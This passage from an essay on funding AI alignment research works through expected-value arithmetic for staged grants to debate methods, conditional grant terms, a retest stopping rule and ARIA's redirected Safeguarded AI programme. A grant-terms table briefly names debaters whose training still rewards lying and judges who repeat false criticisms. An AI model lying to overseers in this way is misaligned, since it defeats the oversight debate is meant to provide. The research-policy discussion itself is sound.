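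A funder should probably choose a few methods that depend on different assumptions and give each enough money for one informative test, rather than support every plausible method.

### Paying for a test first

The funder then has to decide how much to commit before the test. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working and would be worth 80 if it did. The first stage costs 1, in the same units, and ends with a test. The second stage, which makes the method ready for use, costs 10. If the funder pays for both stages now, the expected value is

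0.2 × 80 − 11 = 5.

Under *staged funding*, the funder pays for the first stage now and for the second only if the method passes the test. If the test is perfect, the expected value is

0.2 × (80 − 10) − 1 = 13.

The difference of 8 is the funder's average saving from not paying 10 for a second stage in the 80% of cases where the method would have failed.

Waiting for the test might make the method too late. Let *q* be the probability of this, and suppose nobody finds out until the second stage is finished. The value of staged funding becomes

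0.2 × (80 × (1 − *q*) − 10) − 1 = 13 − 16*q*.

This equals 5 when *q* is one half. If waiting would more likely than not make the method miss its deadline, the funder should pay for everything now, even though most of the money will probably be wasted.

No real test is perfect. If the test passes 80% of methods that work and 20% of those that don't, the funder pays for the second stage in 32% of cases, and the method works in half of those. The value of staged funding falls to 8.6 − 12.8*q*, so full early funding is better when *q* is above about 0.28.

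| Chance that waiting makes the method too late | Fund everything now | Staged, perfect test | Staged, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | −1.0 |

If nothing is late, the funder loses 70 when the test rejects a method that works, but only 10 when it passes one that doesn't. Failures are four times as common as successes in this example, but rejecting an extra tenth of the good methods is still worse than passing an extra tenth of the bad ones. The funder should therefore set a fairly lenient standard. Debate experiments with weak critics have tended to reject good methods, because a method can fail in these experiments but work with better models.

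A funder may also be able to start only the slow parts of the second stage early. For debate, these might include training human judges, collecting problems with reliable answers and keeping a team together. Suppose they cost 2 of the 10, and starting them now removes the risk of being late. With a perfect test, the expected value is

0.2 × (80 − 8) − 3 = 11.4.

That is more than twice the value of funding everything now, and it also beats ordinary staged funding whenever *q* is above 0.1. The figures are invented, but the result holds fairly generally if the slow parts are a small share of the cost. Funders usually think of computing power and large training runs as the main expense, and those can wait for the test.

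A real funder would have to estimate *q* from the method's lead time and from forecasts of AI progress, which keep changing. But the funder controls part of the delay. If the research group has to apply again after passing the test, it could lose months. The funder can reduce *q* at almost no cost by setting the money aside in advance and releasing it as soon as the group passes.

### What a conditional grant should say

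Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and the conditions on its grant concern hiring and computing needs, not research results. Resolution wants to raise larger sums from others once it has shown that its approach works, so later funders may ask for results.

A stricter grant for debate would tie the second payment to a measurement of the missing condition. The funder and the group would agree in advance on the problems, the judge and the simpler methods that debate has to beat. A different group should hold the test problems, since people whose salaries depend on passing have a reason to choose easy ones. The terms should also say what happens after each kind of result:

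| Result of the test | What the funder does |
|---|---|
| The judge is as accurate alone as with debate, because the problems are too easy | Pays for harder problems and repeats the test now |
| The critic is no better than the judge at finding errors | Keeps a small team and repeats the test with the next generation of models |
| The critic is better, but the judge repeats false criticisms | Pays for work on judges and rules, not for stronger debaters |
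| The critic is better and the judge checks its claims, but training still rewards lying | Lowers its estimate sharply and plans to stop |
| The judge does clearly better with debate than with the simpler methods | Releases the second payment |

Attaching too many conditions to funding would do harm, because if every payment depends on a good result, researchers will choose projects that are almost certain to produce one. Lederberg and Tatum could try an unlikely experiment because neither of them needed it to succeed. A funder can reduce the harm by paying in full for any well-run test, including one that fails, and attaching conditions only to a larger second payment.

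New models come out several times a year, so it is better to retest a method when a model is released than on a fixed date. Retesting is cheap if the group has kept its problems and code in order, but the funder still has to decide when to stop.

The earlier example gives a rough *stopping rule*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method will ever work. If it will, each new model generation has a one in three chance of being the first that is capable enough. Each failed retest lowers the funder's estimate that the method will ever work, from 20% to about 14%, 10%, 7%, 5% and then 3%. A retest costs 1, and a pass leads to a second stage worth 70 after its costs, so the expected benefit of the next retest is 70 × 1/3 × the current estimate. After four failures this is about 1.1, so a fifth retest is just worth funding. After five it is about 0.7, and the funder should stop.

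A funder can learn more from failed attempts than by only counting them if it also measures whether the condition the method needs, such as a sufficiently capable model, was present. It can then lower its estimate of the method's chances slightly if the condition was missing and sharply if it was present. A group that stops working on a method can publish its problems, code and failed attempts so that others can resume the work with less effort if something changes.

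Keeping a small team going between retests costs little compared with the largest alignment grants. Five researchers at $400,000 each, including computing, would cost $2 million a year, so the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant would pay for them for 54 years. Good researchers may be harder to keep if most of their work is waiting. They would need other useful work in the meantime, such as improving AI-written critiques that help with current models, and the funder would have to accept that the team spends some of its time on work other than debate.

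### How ARIA changed its plans

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, has already had to redirect a programme because models improved faster than it expected. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed to use powerful AI systems to produce narrower ones with mathematical safety guarantees, for uses such as running critical infrastructure. One part was building the languages and software for writing and checking these guarantees. Another would pay a team to develop the machine learning needed to use them.

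ARIA cancelled the competition to choose that team shortly before applications closed. Its programme director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. ARIA now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities it had planned to pay for. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, writes in the May 2026 plan *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved the £18 million it had reserved for this work to the software tools.

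The programme changed direction partly because models had improved. Ammann also says governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind such guarantees. The programme now concentrates on making important systems harder to attack or break, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA came close to continuing with the competition out of habit. Dalrymple already thought he would probably choose no winner, but he says it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process until ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should just stop. With a written stopping rule, ARIA might have considered that question earlier, before applicants had done most of their work.

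A funder of debate research could spend mainly on trained human judges, problems with carefully checked answers, and proofs about which debate rules are safe, because AI companies have less reason to pay for these. The companies are already paying for stronger models, so the funder could leave developing the debaters to them.

This would go wrong if the companies' models didn't develop the skill the method needed. ARIA faces the same risk. Ammann's evidence of rapid progress includes Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilding a 16,000-line software toolkit that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. But the programme needs models that can also prove software is safe, which is a different skill from writing it. The programme ends in late 2027, so ARIA has about a year to find out whether models can do both well enough with its tools.
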